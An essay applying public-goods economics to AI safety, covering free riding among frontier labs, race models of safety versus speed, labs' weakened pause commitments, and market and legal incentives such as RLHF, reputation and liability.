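# AI safety as a public good: free riding, accelerationist expectations and the size of safety teams at frontier labs

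## What a public good is, and which parts of AI safety are one

AI safety is work to prevent accidents, misuse and other serious harm from AI systems. Some of it happens inside frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Universities, charities and governments fund other safety work. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* includes a September 2024 statement in which a group of scientists called on the world to recognise AI safety as a "global public good" because the risks are global.

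Economists use "public good" in a narrower sense, and they predict that people and companies acting separately will pay for too little of one, because each can enjoy what the others pay for. If AI safety is a public good in this sense, competing labs probably spend too little on it. The prediction also gives a reason to suspect that accelerationists, who hold that AI progress should go faster or at least should not slow down, are counting on somebody else to make the technology safe. Both ideas depend on how well AI safety fits the economist's definition, and some parts fit much better than others.

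### The streetlight

A public good is something people can use without leaving less for others (non-rivalry) and cannot easily be stopped from using (non-excludability). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* uses the example of a streetlight. If Bob pays for a streetlight outside his house, his neighbour Sally can walk home by its light too. He cannot stop her from using the light, and her use doesn't reduce the light he gets. Her benefit is an externality, meaning a cost or benefit that falls on someone other than the person who decides to act.

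Suppose the lamp costs 150 and is worth 100 to each of them. Together they value it at 200, so they should buy it, and if they split the bill, each comes out 25 ahead. But if Bob buys it alone, he loses 50 while Sally gains 100 for nothing. Bob does better by keeping his money whatever Sally does, and the same is true of her, so neither buys it.

People free ride when they benefit from a good they value but contribute little or nothing because they expect others to provide it. If Sally wants a street lamp but doesn't contribute because she expects Bob to pay for it, and he does, she free rides. A good is undersupplied when one more unit would be worth more to everyone combined than it would cost. For example, a street has too few lamps if the neighbours together would value another one at more than its price.

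### Four labs and one stock of safety work

The same reasoning applies to a good that comes in varying amounts. Suppose four labs all benefit from a common stock of safety work, S, which is the sum of what they each do. Each lab gains 100·ln(S), where ln is the natural logarithm, and each unit of work costs the lab that does it 10. The logarithm gives the work diminishing returns, since each doubling of S adds the same amount, about 69, whether from 5 units to 10 or from 40 to 80. One more unit is worth roughly 100/S to each lab.

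A lab that decides alone compares its own benefit from another unit, 100/S, with the cost of 10. The benefit exceeds the cost only while the total, S, is below 10. Once the total reaches 10, no lab has a reason to add to it, whoever did the work. So the four labs produce 10 units between them, not 10 each.

If the four labs decide together, they count the value of a unit to all of them, 400/S, which equals the cost at S = 40. If the rest of the world gains as much as the labs do, a unit is worth 800/S to everyone, and the right level is 80.

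| Total safety work (S) | Value to each lab | Cost to each lab, split equally | Net gain to each lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 230 | 25 | 205 |
| 40 | 369 | 100 | 269 |
| 80 | 438 | 200 | 238 |

Every lab is better off with a total of 40 units than with 10. But if three labs contribute ten units each, the fourth gets a benefit of 340 by contributing nothing, compared with 269 after costs if it also contributes ten. This incentive to free ride explains the gap between 10 and 40. The gap between 40 and 80 exists because even labs in perfect agreement would stop at 40, since beyond that point they would bear the whole cost while outsiders got half the benefit.

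In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, the economist Hal Varian derived the general pattern for teams that keep a computer system running. When contributors are identical, adding more of them leaves the total effort unchanged, even though the best total for the group rises. When they differ, the one with the most to gain relative to its costs supplies all the effort. If one of the four labs gained 200·ln(S), it would raise the total to 20, and the other three would add nothing because each wants a total of only 10.

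Real people are less calculating than the four-lab model assumes. In the experiments that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reviews, participants who could have contributed nothing typically gave between 40 and 60 per cent of the total that would have been best for the group, though contributions fell as the game went on. Small groups also cooperate more easily, and there are only a handful of frontier labs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* quotes David Hume's remark that two neighbours can agree to drain a shared meadow where a thousand people could not. The model is therefore a better guide to the direction of the shortfall than to its size.

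### Four things that go by the name of safety

AI itself does not fit the definition of a public good well, because an AI company can close a customer's account. The philosopher Tim Juvshik called it a public good in 2023 and compared it to a subway, but a subway does not fit well either, since a turnstile keeps out people without tickets. "AI safety" is too broad to classify as a whole because it covers at least four things with different economics.

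Product safety, the work that makes a model reliable and acceptable to paying customers, is mostly a private good. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) explained why a company would pay for this work out of self-interest. Customers who can tell a safe product from an unsafe one will pay more for it, and an unsafe release can damage the company's reputation, bring lawsuits or provoke regulation. An externality arises when the product harms people who didn't buy it. Their example is Volkswagen's 2018 recall of more than 8,000 vehicles over a possible brake fault, which could have injured pedestrians as well as drivers. An AI counterpart, from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, is a system that people use to make intimate images of someone without consent, which harms a person who is not the customer.

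A company's incentive to invest in safety also depends on its place in the supply chain. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) modelled a language-model provider that sells to several competing firms. Competition generally led those firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The provider could still invest too little, because it did not collect the full value of its safety work.

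Safety research produces knowledge of how to keep advanced AI from causing serious harm. Once published, that knowledge is close to a textbook public good. If one lab publishes a way to detect that a model is lying, every other lab can read the paper and use the method without taking anything away from the first. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, see public-good features in this knowledge, while the computing power, money and skilled people needed to produce it are as rival and excludable as any other resource.

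Published tests are one example of a public good in AI safety. According to *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026), a benchmark (a standard set of tasks for measuring models) is non-rival and non-excludable once it serves as a public standard. Its maker bears the cost, while researchers, regulators, corporate buyers and the public all benefit. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) adds that exploratory safety research is likely to be undersupplied because it needs money up front and its results spill over to others. This is an inference from how research usually works, and these papers don't measure the shortfall.

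Some safety research also earns back what a lab spends on it. Blomquist and colleagues list shutdown mechanisms and incident-response protocols as separate from making models more capable, but not reliability improvements, because these also improve performance, which a lab can sell. The free-rider argument is strongest for research that doesn't also give the lab something to sell.

A finding that a lab keeps secret is excludable but still non-rival, since a competitor's use would not use it up. Economists call such goods club goods, and the usual example is a film in a cinema. The lab can charge for access or use the method to win customers, so it has a private reason to do the work. De Neufville (2021) points out in *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence* that private and group interests are typically easy to align for club goods, because the owner can limit use to people who pay.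 Outsiders can't apply a secret method to their own models, but everybody is safer if it makes the lab's own model less likely to cause a disaster.

Restraint means developing or releasing AI more slowly than a lab could, in order to lower a risk that others share. The lab contributes by holding back, as a factory does when it limits its pollution. Restraint is a public good when the catastrophe it helps prevent would hit everyone, because prevention also protects the lab's rivals and people who have never used an AI system. If the harm would affect only the lab's own customers, a delay is a matter of product safety.

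*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contains a two-firm version of the argument. Let V be the value of winning, I the cost of the investment, π the chance that deployment goes safely, and D the loss to each firm if it does not. In a winner-takes-all contest, a leader that counts only its own losses deploys once V exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/π. Someone deciding for both firms counts the loss twice and waits until V exceeds (I + 2(1 − π)D)/π. With I = 10, D = 100 and a 90 per cent chance of safety, the two thresholds are about 22 and 33. The leader therefore deploys too early even though it fully counts its own loss. Including losses to people outside the two firms would widen the gap.

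Juvshik applied the idea to a March 2023 open letter's proposal to pause training of the most powerful models for at least six months. Companies that ignored a voluntary pause would still benefit from the safer development that the others' pause brought about, and they might also pull ahead of the companies that paused. That commercial gain is separate from free riding and would exist even if nobody valued safety.

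### Sums, best shots and weakest links

Free riding also depends on how separate efforts combine. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) distinguished three rules for combining them, which Varian illustrates with the walls of a city.

Under summation, the builders all work on one wall, and its strength is the sum of their efforts. This is the rule in the four-lab example. Routine testing fits it reasonably well, because each lab that tests models for dangerous behaviour and publishes its findings adds to shared knowledge. Free riding takes its ordinary form, in which each lab does less as the others do more.

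Under the best-shot rule there are several walls, and only the highest one matters. A safety method that every lab can copy fits this rule, because once one lab has found a reliable method, the inferior ones are redundant. Hirshleifer found that undersupply tends to be worse under this rule than under summation. One difficulty is that the four labs' efforts don't add up. If each does 2.5 units, the result is 2.5, not 10. To reach 10, one lab has to do all ten units while the other three wait, and each lab would rather wait. In Varian's simpler model, where every unit costs the same, the shortfall is the same as under summation, so Hirshleifer's result depends on the assumptions about costs and preferences.

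The weakest-link rule applies when the lowest effort sets everyone's protection, as with a wall that attackers can cross at its lowest point. It applies to AI if one careless developer is enough to cause a catastrophe. Labs have less reason to free ride under this rule, because a lab that cuts its effort also lowers its own protection. With the numbers used above, each lab is willing to match the others up to 10 units, which is also the level the four would choose together. The best level for the whole world is 20 units. Raising the minimum by one unit costs 40, because all four labs must do more work, and at 20 units the world's benefit from one more unit is 800/20, which is also 40.

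However, any equal level below 10 is also stable, because no lab gains by exceeding the lowest. If labs expect little safety work from each other, each will do little. The lab that values safety least also limits the level for all. If one lab gains only 30·ln(S), it stops at 3 units, and the other three have no reason to go further.

Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested the three rules on people who contributed in turn. The results strongly confirmed the theory, which predicts the least free riding under the weakest-link rule and the most under the best-shot rule.

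Actual AI risk is probably a mixture. Suppose any of four labs could independently cause a catastrophe, and each has a 99 per cent chance of avoiding one. The chance that all four avoid one is about 96 per cent. If one lab's chance drops to 80 per cent, the joint chance falls to about 78 per cent. The careless lab then accounts for most of the danger, but care at the other three still reduces the risk.

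### When low spending is free riding

According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), each actor benefits when others invest in safety and prefers that others bear the cost. This creates an incentive to free ride, but people do not always act on their incentives. Someone free rides only if they value the good, benefit from it, and contribute less because they expect others to provide it.

A free rider relies on others to do work he wants done. A neighbour who declines to pay for a street lamp because he likes dark streets is therefore not free riding. The same is true of a developer who does no safety research because he thinks the danger from AI is imaginary, or who accepts the danger but doesn't support a particular line of research because he thinks it is useless. These developers may be wrong, and their mistake may leave everyone less safe.

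Under the condition about expectations, a lab that cuts its safety work because it expects rivals to cut theirs also doesn't count as a free rider. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on free riding describes a related motive, the wish not to be a "sucker" whose contributions others exploit. Both motives can worsen the undersupply. A group can also have a free-rider problem without any free riders, because nobody can free ride on a good that nobody produces.

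We can't tell from a lab's budget and staff count alone what it expects others to do. Better evidence would be a lab cutting its safety spending because a charity has raised its own, which economists call crowding out, or a person saying outright that somebody else will take care of the problem.

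## The case that competing developers supply too little safety

People who expect competing developers to supply too little safety argue that a developer bears the whole burden of being careful, gets only part of the benefit, and may lose ground to a less careful rival. This argument does not assume that developers are careless.

The research group AI Impacts (2016) made an early version of this argument about governments, using the economist Scott Barrett's classification of global public goods. It compared working out how to control an AI far more capable than people to deflecting an asteroid, because one country's success would protect everyone and at least one country would probably gain enough to pay for the work alone. It compared restraint to not using nuclear weapons, which protects people only as long as every country refrains. AI Impacts expected governments to make a serious attempt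 at the technical problem if they were not racing each other, but thought restraint would be hard to secure.

In 2019, Askell and two colleagues, all then at OpenAI, applied the argument to companies. Customers, courts and regulators push most firms towards safety, but the researchers thought this pressure was weaker for AI companies and that competition weakened it further. Blomquist and colleagues wrote in March 2025 that companies and countries may underinvest in safety because they can benefit from other people's safety work without paying for it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues listed the problem under "market failures" in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* and warned that a firm that delays a release for more testing can lose customers to a less cautious competitor.

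These statements combine three mechanisms. Rivals can use a lab's safety research for free, a lab's accidents can hurt people outside the company, and safety work can slow a lab down in a race. These problems need different remedies. For example, a government grant for shared research would not slow a race.

### Research that rivals can use

If a lab spends $10 million on a safety method that three rivals then adopt, it pays to make four companies safer but can charge only its own customers. Patents and secrecy can delay the spread of such methods, but Blomquist and colleagues expect the methods to influence practice across the field eventually.

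The four-lab example left out the competitive disadvantage of sharing safety work. A rival that gets a safety method for free can spend the money it saves on a better model, and the method itself may make that model more capable. A lab may therefore keep its findings secret, which leaves the other labs' models without the protection. Blomquist and colleagues think countries that want to stay ahead of one another face the same temptation.

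One lab might still gain enough to do the research alone. The economist Mancur Olson called a group with such a member a "privileged group", and Blomquist and colleagues suggest that great powers may be such members in AI safety. This is also why AI Impacts could be fairly hopeful about technical work. But the amount that one party gains from providing can still be far too small. In the four-lab example, a single lab would do 10 units of work, while the best amount for the world as a whole was 80.

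Spillovers do not explain every shortfall. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), developers could have prevented many recent AI incidents with existing methods, and better methods will not be enough without stronger incentives to use them. A developer that fails to use a published method is avoiding the cost of applying it rather than waiting for somebody else to invent it.

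### Harm to people who are not customers

A developer has less reason to pay for safety when other people suffer the damage. Bengio and colleagues expect developers to have weaker incentives to prevent harm that is spread thinly, arrives late or is hard to trace. Victims can sue under existing law, but they may struggle to connect an injury to a particular design choice. The company that trained the model, the one that built an application on it, the one that deployed it and the user may all share responsibility.

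AI products can harm people who didn't buy them. Askell and colleagues give the example of software that courts buy to predict whether defendants will reoffend, where a biased prediction hurts the defendant. Some victims, such as future generations, cannot respond because they can neither sue a company nor stop buying from it.

Very large disasters create a further gap between a company's losses and society's, because a company cannot lose more than it owns. Suppose a company worth $500 billion has a 1 per cent chance of causing $50 trillion of damage. Society's expected loss is $500 billion, but the company's is $5 billion. A precaution that halves the risk is worth $250 billion to society and $2.5 billion to the company, so the company would turn it down if it cost $3 billion.

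An anonymous respondent in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, summed up the position as "privatized profits but socialized harms", and added that recklessness at other companies endangers every AI company's own employees. This is one person's opinion, but it explains why labs themselves could benefit from an agreement to be careful.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) estimated how much society might be willing to pay. If avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, and the danger falls within the next 20 years, spending 5 per cent of GDP a year could be justified. In most of the cases Jones modelled, spending at least 1 per cent of GDP was worthwhile even if future generations counted for nothing. One per cent of US GDP is roughly $300 billion a year. These estimates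 depend on whether the money would reduce the risk, and they do not show how much of it the labs should pay.

Other industries have narrowed the gap between private and public costs. Drug companies also profit from getting to market early, but Askell and colleagues argue that they do not compete by cutting safety because regulation, lawsuits and customers make them pay for more of the harm they cause. They consider AI a harder case because regulators may not be able to tell how risky a system is, companies can move to another country, and lawsuits would be useless after a catastrophe that left no working courts.

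### The race for first place

A race can reduce safety even at a company that expects to pay for all the harm it causes, because a rival may use the time the company spends on testing to get ahead. If one company cuts its testing, it gains ground and the others have a reason to cut theirs. Askell and colleagues point out that the companies may end up in much the same order as before, but with more dangerous systems.

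This only happens if companies benefit from being early. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that latecomers often do better, because they can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. They present their analysis as a pessimistic scenario in which the first company has at least a moderate advantage.

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a race with a single winner. Each team has a fixed level of skill and chooses how much care to take, from 0 to 1. Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus care finishes first. The probability that the winner's AI avoids disaster equals the care the winner took. If the winner chose 0.7, there is a 30 per cent chance of a disaster that ruins every team.

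Teams in the model also differ in enmity, which is how much they mind losing. A team with an enmity of 0 is equally happy whoever builds a safe AI, while for a team with an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows that the leader is 0.3 ahead in skill, and enmity is 1. If the leader sets its level of care at 0.8, the runner-up can win by setting its own slightly below 0.5. The runner-up then has almost an even chance of a safe victory, whereas it would otherwise get nothing. To remove this temptation, the leader has to cut its care to 0.3. It still wins, but with a 70 per cent chance of disaster. In general, the leader's care equals its lead divided by the level of enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

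More teams raise the risk because the best two are likely to be closer in skill. If each team's skill is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the best team's average lead over the second is a third with two teams and a sixth with five. With enmity at 1, the average chance of disaster rises from 67 to 83 per cent.

Knowledge of each other's progress can also make the race more dangerous. If two teams know nothing about anyone's skill, including their own, each chooses a care level of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. When they know both teams' skill, the chance averages 67 per cent, because a team that knows it is just behind can work out exactly how much care to give up to win, instead of guessing whether giving up any would help.

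*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* summarises how it can be rational for each participant to reduce safety in order to win, even if this creates a high risk of a calamity in which nobody wins. The danger is much smaller when skill matters more than cutting corners, because a participant with a big enough lead can take full care and still win.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that each divide a budget between speed and safety as they compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. In the model, when more firms share the same total resources, a larger share goes to speed and the risk rises.

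When the number of competing firms exceeds a threshold, they keep racing even though each expects AGI to leave it worse off. In an interview with UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school, Dziuda explained that a firm that drops out will still suffer if another causes a catastrophe, so it may as well try to win. Below the same threshold, extra resources can make AGI safer as well as faster, but above it they increase the risk.

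However, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also found that rivals slow down if one firm credibly commits to doing so. A firm can therefore have a selfish reason to slow down first, if it can convince its rivals that it will keep its word. This differs from the four-lab example, where extra safety work by one lab makes the others do less.

### Eighteen months or 69

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) estimated how much of the rush comes from the race and how much from the externality. The model covers the "takeoff period", which runs from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs each choose how much of their computing power to devote to making models more capable. A fixed 5 per cent goes to safety, and whatever remains after both serves customers.

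A catastrophe at any of the three labs destroys the value of all of them. If there is no catastrophe, one lab wins a commercial prize. Finishing a year ahead of a rival multiplies a lab's odds of beating that rival by 2.5.

Slowing down gives safety researchers longer to learn before each more powerful model arrives, but it also exposes people to dangerous models for longer. Gan adds up the danger over the whole period into a total, H. The chance of catastrophe is then 1 − e^(−H), so a 75 per cent chance corresponds to an H of about 1.39. At racing speed the extra learning matters more than the longer exposure, and H would fall by about 0.083 if all three labs took another month.

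A lab thinking of slowing down by itself would reason as follows:

1. The delay costs it 0.0025 because it has to wait longer for its money, and 0.025 because its chance of the prize falls. The total cost is 0.0275.
2. Since only one of the three labs is slowing down, the danger falls by a third of 0.083, or just under 0.028. That is barely enough to cover the cost, so the lab has no reason to slow down further.
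3. The other two labs each get the same reduction in danger for nothing. The lab ignores their benefit, which is twice as large as its own.

Under a common rule, the labs all slow down together. Each gets the full 0.083 reduction in danger, keeps the same chance of the prize, and loses only the 0.0025 from waiting. The labs would therefore agree to extend the slowdown from 18 months to 69, the point at which another month would reduce the danger by no more than 0.0025.

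| | Computing power spent on capability | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| The race remains, but each lab counts all the danger it adds | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Speed no longer affects the prize, but each lab counts only its own share of the danger | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

(The 37 months comes from putting the 3.1 per cent share into Gan's formula for arrival dates.)

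The common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points, from 75 to 6 per cent. If the contest for the prize is removed first, that accounts for 63 points, or 91 per cent of the drop. If the externality is removed first, the chance falls to 33 per cent, and ending the contest then accounts for only 39 per cent of the drop. The contest's share averages 65 per cent across the two orders. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A lab that counts only a third of the benefit of slowing down needs three times as much benefit before it will risk losing the prize.

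The contest matters less if AI is less dangerous. When Gan lowered the chance of catastrophe at full speed to 25 per cent, the contest accounted for 69 per cent of the gap if it was removed before the externality and 20 per cent if it was removed after. The average was 44 per cent, so the externality became the larger part of the gap.

The 18 months, the 75 per cent risk and the three labs are assumptions that Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing labs spend half of their computing power on capability, and set the strength of the contest to produce that result. Impatience and the externality together explain only 0.0075 of the 0.083, so the contest had to account for the rest. The model produces the 69 months and the division between the two forces, but both depend on those choices.

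The scenario assumes that 55 per cent of computing power goes to capability research, which may be too low. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, reports that at least 73 per cent of one frontier lab's spending on computing in 2026 went on something other than serving paying customers. Raising the assumption to 75 per cent makes little difference to the contest's share of the gap, which rises from 91 to 92 per cent when the contest goes first.

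The result depends more on other assumptions. The labs do not settle at half of their computing power at any strength of contest if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, or if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8 per cent. Surveys of AI researchers typically find a median estimate of 5 to 10 per cent for the general risk, although Gan expects the risk to be higher in a full-speed takeoff. If safety knowledge did not improve with time, slowing down would only prolong the danger, so a racing lab would not choose to do it and a common rule would not require it.

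The labs also have to choose one fixed level of research, whereas Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh (2026) let two firms change pace and found that high risk rules out an endless race. Gan's common rule is the best one for the labs alone. It leaves out the losses to the rest of the world from a catastrophe and to customers from waiting for better AI.

In this model, requiring more safety work does not slow the labs down. If every lab had to spend 25 per cent of its computing power on safety, the labs would raise the share spent on capability research from 50 to 75 per cent. The chance of catastrophe would fall to 54 per cent, whereas a common rule that also limited speed would reduce it to 4 per cent. A lab could therefore have a large safety team and still develop capabilities too fast. The White House accord of September 2026 provides for safety audits but does not limit speed, so Gan expects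 the race to continue as fast as before.

One lab can help by slowing down alone, but much less than a common rule would. If it cut capability research to 0.06 per cent, its rivals would go from 50 to 35 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 57 per cent. That reduction is about a quarter of what the common rule would achieve.

Spillovers of capability research can reduce the undersupply of safety. If every lab immediately published everything it learned about making models more capable, no lab could get ahead, and in Gan's model they would all slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, labs publish late and leave things out, and foreign rivals can also use what they publish.

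### Promises to pause

If restraint is a public good, we would expect labs to be reluctant to promise it unilaterally. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) contains some evidence that they are. Seven outside reviewers graded nine AI companies, and the institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models came close to a danger threshold.

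Anthropic had promised to pause regardless of what its competitors did. It now promises only to consider a pause, depending partly on what they do. OpenAI's framework also lets it adjust its requirements in response to competitors. The reviewers found that Google DeepMind had in effect cancelled its earlier commitments and that Meta had backed away from its own. The evidence linking these two changes to competitors is weaker, consisting mainly of a reviewer's general remark that none of the developers has to apply its rules strictly if others do not.

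Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have said they could support a pause. However, they want well-funded companies in several countries to stop at the same time, under terms everyone can verify, and none has offered to stop first.

Axios, in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, cautioned that the Future of Life Institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns, which is a good reason to be careful with the grades. Changes to the companies' safety promises are easier to check because the companies publish their frameworks, but a company that weakened a promise might not have kept the stronger version anyway.

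The retreat fits the race models well. In Gan's model, a voluntary promise to go slowly would not last, because each lab would gain by speeding up again. Askell and colleagues list five things that make cooperation easier: trust, large shared gains, large shared losses if everyone defects, little to gain from cheating, and little to lose if others cheat. A promise that depends on what competitors do protects a lab from losses if they cheat.

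A lab that promises to pause if its rivals do is offering to contribute to safety just when a free rider would stop contributing. But the lab may risk little by making this offer if it thinks its conditions will never be met.

A lab might also attach conditions because it fears that someone worse will win. Askell and colleagues mention a company that thinks releasing its own system is worse than releasing nothing, but does so anyway because it thinks a rival's would be worse. Suppose a lab believes that the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if it wins and 30 per cent if either of two rivals does, and that all three are equally likely to win. The overall chance is then about 23 per cent, but it rises to 30 per cent if the lab pauses alone and the others carry on as before. A lab that cared only about preventing a catastrophe would therefore refuse to pause alone but gladly join a pause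 by everyone, and its promise could be worded exactly like that of a lab protecting its profits.

Good intentions would not necessarily make the race safer. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, enmity has the same effect whether it comes from greed or from a sincere belief that a rival's victory would be terrible. If a team has a lead of 0.3, raising enmity from 0.3 to 1 reduces its level of care from 1, the maximum, to 0.3. If three labs each believe they are the most careful, at least two are wrong, but all three have a reason to keep going.

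The labs' behavior in other situations could reveal more about their motives. A lab that mainly fears a reckless winner should be willing to fall behind a rival it considers equally careful, and to give its safety methods to the rivals it trusts least. A lab that mainly wants the prize would avoid both if they meant losing customers. Support for regulation is weaker evidence because, as Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris, firms may want common rules simply to relieve the pressure to keep up.

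## The case that customers, courts and self-interest pay for safety

The argument that labs undersupply safety is that they pay for the work while other people get most of the benefit. The main reply is that much of this work pays for itself. Customers want models that do what they ask without embarrassing them. Courts can make a company pay for the harm it causes, and a lab's owners and staff would suffer in a disaster along with everyone else. If these pressures are strong enough, a lab that cares only about profit will still spend a lot on safety.

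### Training that makes a model safer and easier to sell

Economists call it joint production when one activity yields two goods, as sheep farming yields wool and meat. Training a language model to follow instructions and avoid harm can likewise make it both safer and more useful.

The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A model that has only learned to predict text may respond to a question with more questions instead of an answer. To correct this, developers ask people to compare pairs of the model's answers and choose the better one. A second model learns to predict those choices, and developers use its predictions as scores to train the first model to give answers people would prefer. People generally prefer answers that are both helpful and inoffensive, so the same training improves both.

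In 2016 Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter, where it quickly learned from users to repeat racial slurs and deny the Holocaust. In *Which Future?*, the scientist and writer Michael Nielsen (2026) says he thinks this failure helped push OpenAI and Anthropic to develop RLHF and similar methods, a result he calls "market-supplied safety". In an earlier essay, *ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025), he wrote that RLHF was crucial to ChatGPT's launch because it made the chatbot much more polite.

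Safety training need not make a model less capable. *SafeWork-R1* (2025) describes a model designed to improve safety and intelligence together. In the paper's user tests, it performed about as well as leading models, and better on some measures of safety, values and knowledge. That removes one reason for a company to avoid safety training, although it doesn't show that customers would pay extra for safety.

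Joint production increases the amount of safety work in the four-lab example, where each unit cost 10 and the labs stopped at 10 units between them. If each unit also brings the lab that does it 6 in extra sales, its net cost is only 4, and the labs continue to 25 units. If it brings in more than 10, each lab does the work whatever the others do. The 25 units are still below the best level for the world, which is 80 if the extra sales are taken from rivals and 200 if they come from making customers better off.

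Alignment work that helps sell AI also speeds up its development. In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, Nielsen (2023) called practical work on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) "extremely accelerationist". If ChatGPT had behaved like Tay, he argued, newspapers would still be giving AI only minor mentions. Instead, its success attracted customers and investors and helped start a race. Nielsen sees this as a dilemma rather than a simple reason to stop, because building a safe system requires such work. By 2025 he believed that many people working on alignment at OpenAI and Anthropic had made human extinction or something similarly bad more likely, though he hoped he was wrong.

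Nobody knows how much later the boom would have come without RLHF. But his argument partly supports the market case, because labs have a reason to pay for work that wins customers.

RLHF also covers less than its commercial success suggests. The people who compare answers can reward only what they can judge. They will notice an insult, but they may miss a subtle error in a long program, and they cannot rate how a model will behave in a situation that has never come up.

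Customers may also have little interest in preventing other people's misuse. Nielsen cites a finding by the biologist Kevin Esvelt's group that a few hundred dollars of further training could make an openly available language model far more helpful to someone trying to produce pandemic agents. A company that uses the same model to answer customers' emails loses nothing directly from this weakness. Other customers want fewer safeguards. Nielsen expects armed forces to resist restrictions on what a model will tell them, and he suggests that xAI may have tuned its Grok chatbot differently from rival chatbots to attract users who think of themselves as edgier.

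### Reputation and lawsuits

Companies have recognised for years that faulty AI could cost them money. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) quotes Microsoft's 2018 annual report, in which the company warned investors that flawed algorithms or biased data could lead to competitive harm, legal liability and damage to its brand. Companies have since paid fines, legal fees and compensation to victims after AI incidents, and have lost market share, according to *When AI Fails, What Works?* (2026).

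*RealHarm* (2025) reviews published failures of chatbots and other language-model applications. Almost 90 per cent of the incidents damaged the reputation of the organisation that deployed the system. In about a fifth of those cases the consequences were severe, and the organisation often took the system offline. Legal liability came up in just over 10 per cent of incidents. The review covers only failures that became public, so it probably overstates how often a failure hurts a company's reputation. The organisations affected included the delivery company DPD and a Chevrolet dealership, neither of which trains frontier models.

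It is less clear that customers reward a company they trust. Zou (2026) surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants for *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*. Among those who ranked both Anthropic's Claude and ChatGPT, 59 per cent trusted Claude more, as did 66 per cent of those who ranked both Claude and Google's Gemini. Yet Claude was the main assistant for only 7 per cent of users, compared with 58 per cent for ChatGPT and 25 per cent for Gemini.

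People who had used Claude also trusted it much more. Some 76 per cent of them put it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 41 per cent of those who had only heard of it. Zou concludes that using Claude leads people to trust it, but people who already trust it may instead be more likely to choose it.

In an experiment with hypothetical subscription plans, users were willing to pay $11.20 a month to keep human reviewers from reading their conversations. Customers will therefore pay for protection that they understand and that the plan spells out. Almost everyone in the survey worried about privacy, but whether they acted depended more on knowing a company's policy than on how worried they were. Zou's questions about trust concerned the responsible handling of information, so the answers are weak evidence of demand for protection against catastrophe.

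Customers cannot easily compare assistants on how often they fail when failures are rare. Suppose one assistant fails seriously once in a million conversations and another once in ten million. A person who has 1,000 conversations a year has a 0.1 per cent chance of seeing a failure with the first and a 0.01 per cent chance with the second. Almost nobody would notice the difference from experience. But if each assistant has 100 million such users, the first causes about 100,000 serious failures a year and the second 10,000. Journalists and independent testers could reveal a gap of that size, but they have much less evidence about failures that have never happened.

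Courts can make a company pay even if its customers don't notice a problem. But the limit described earlier, that a company cannot lose more than it owns, affects which precautions it chooses as well as how much it spends. Suppose a company worth $200 billion can buy either or both of two precautions, at $1.5 billion each:

| Precaution | Gain to society | Gain to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Removes a 10% chance of a $20 billion accident | $2 billion | $2 billion |
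| Removes a 0.5% chance of a $10 trillion disaster | $50 billion | $1 billion |

The company buys the first precaution and turns down the second, although the second is worth 25 times as much to society. Higher damages would not change its decision, because the disaster would already cost it everything it owns.

Cristian Trout, who works for an AI insurer, makes a similar distinction in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* He finds that market pressure adds to the effect of the courts when a product hurts its own buyers or the damage is small, but does much less to prevent catastrophes that hurt bystanders. Companies may also take less care if they expect the government to rescue them, or if overconfident founders underestimate the danger.

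### Why a lab might give its safety findings away

If an accident at one lab would drive customers away from AI altogether, its rivals have a reason to help prevent it. They might therefore share their safety methods while keeping their other research secret.

Suppose four labs each have a 5 per cent chance of causing a serious accident next year, and any accident would cost every lab $2 billion in lost business. One lab develops a method that lowers the chance to 2 per cent. Using the method saves that lab an expected $60 million. If the other three adopt it too, the first lab saves another $180 million, because their accidents become less likely. It should give the method away unless doing so would cost it more than $180 million in competitive advantage.

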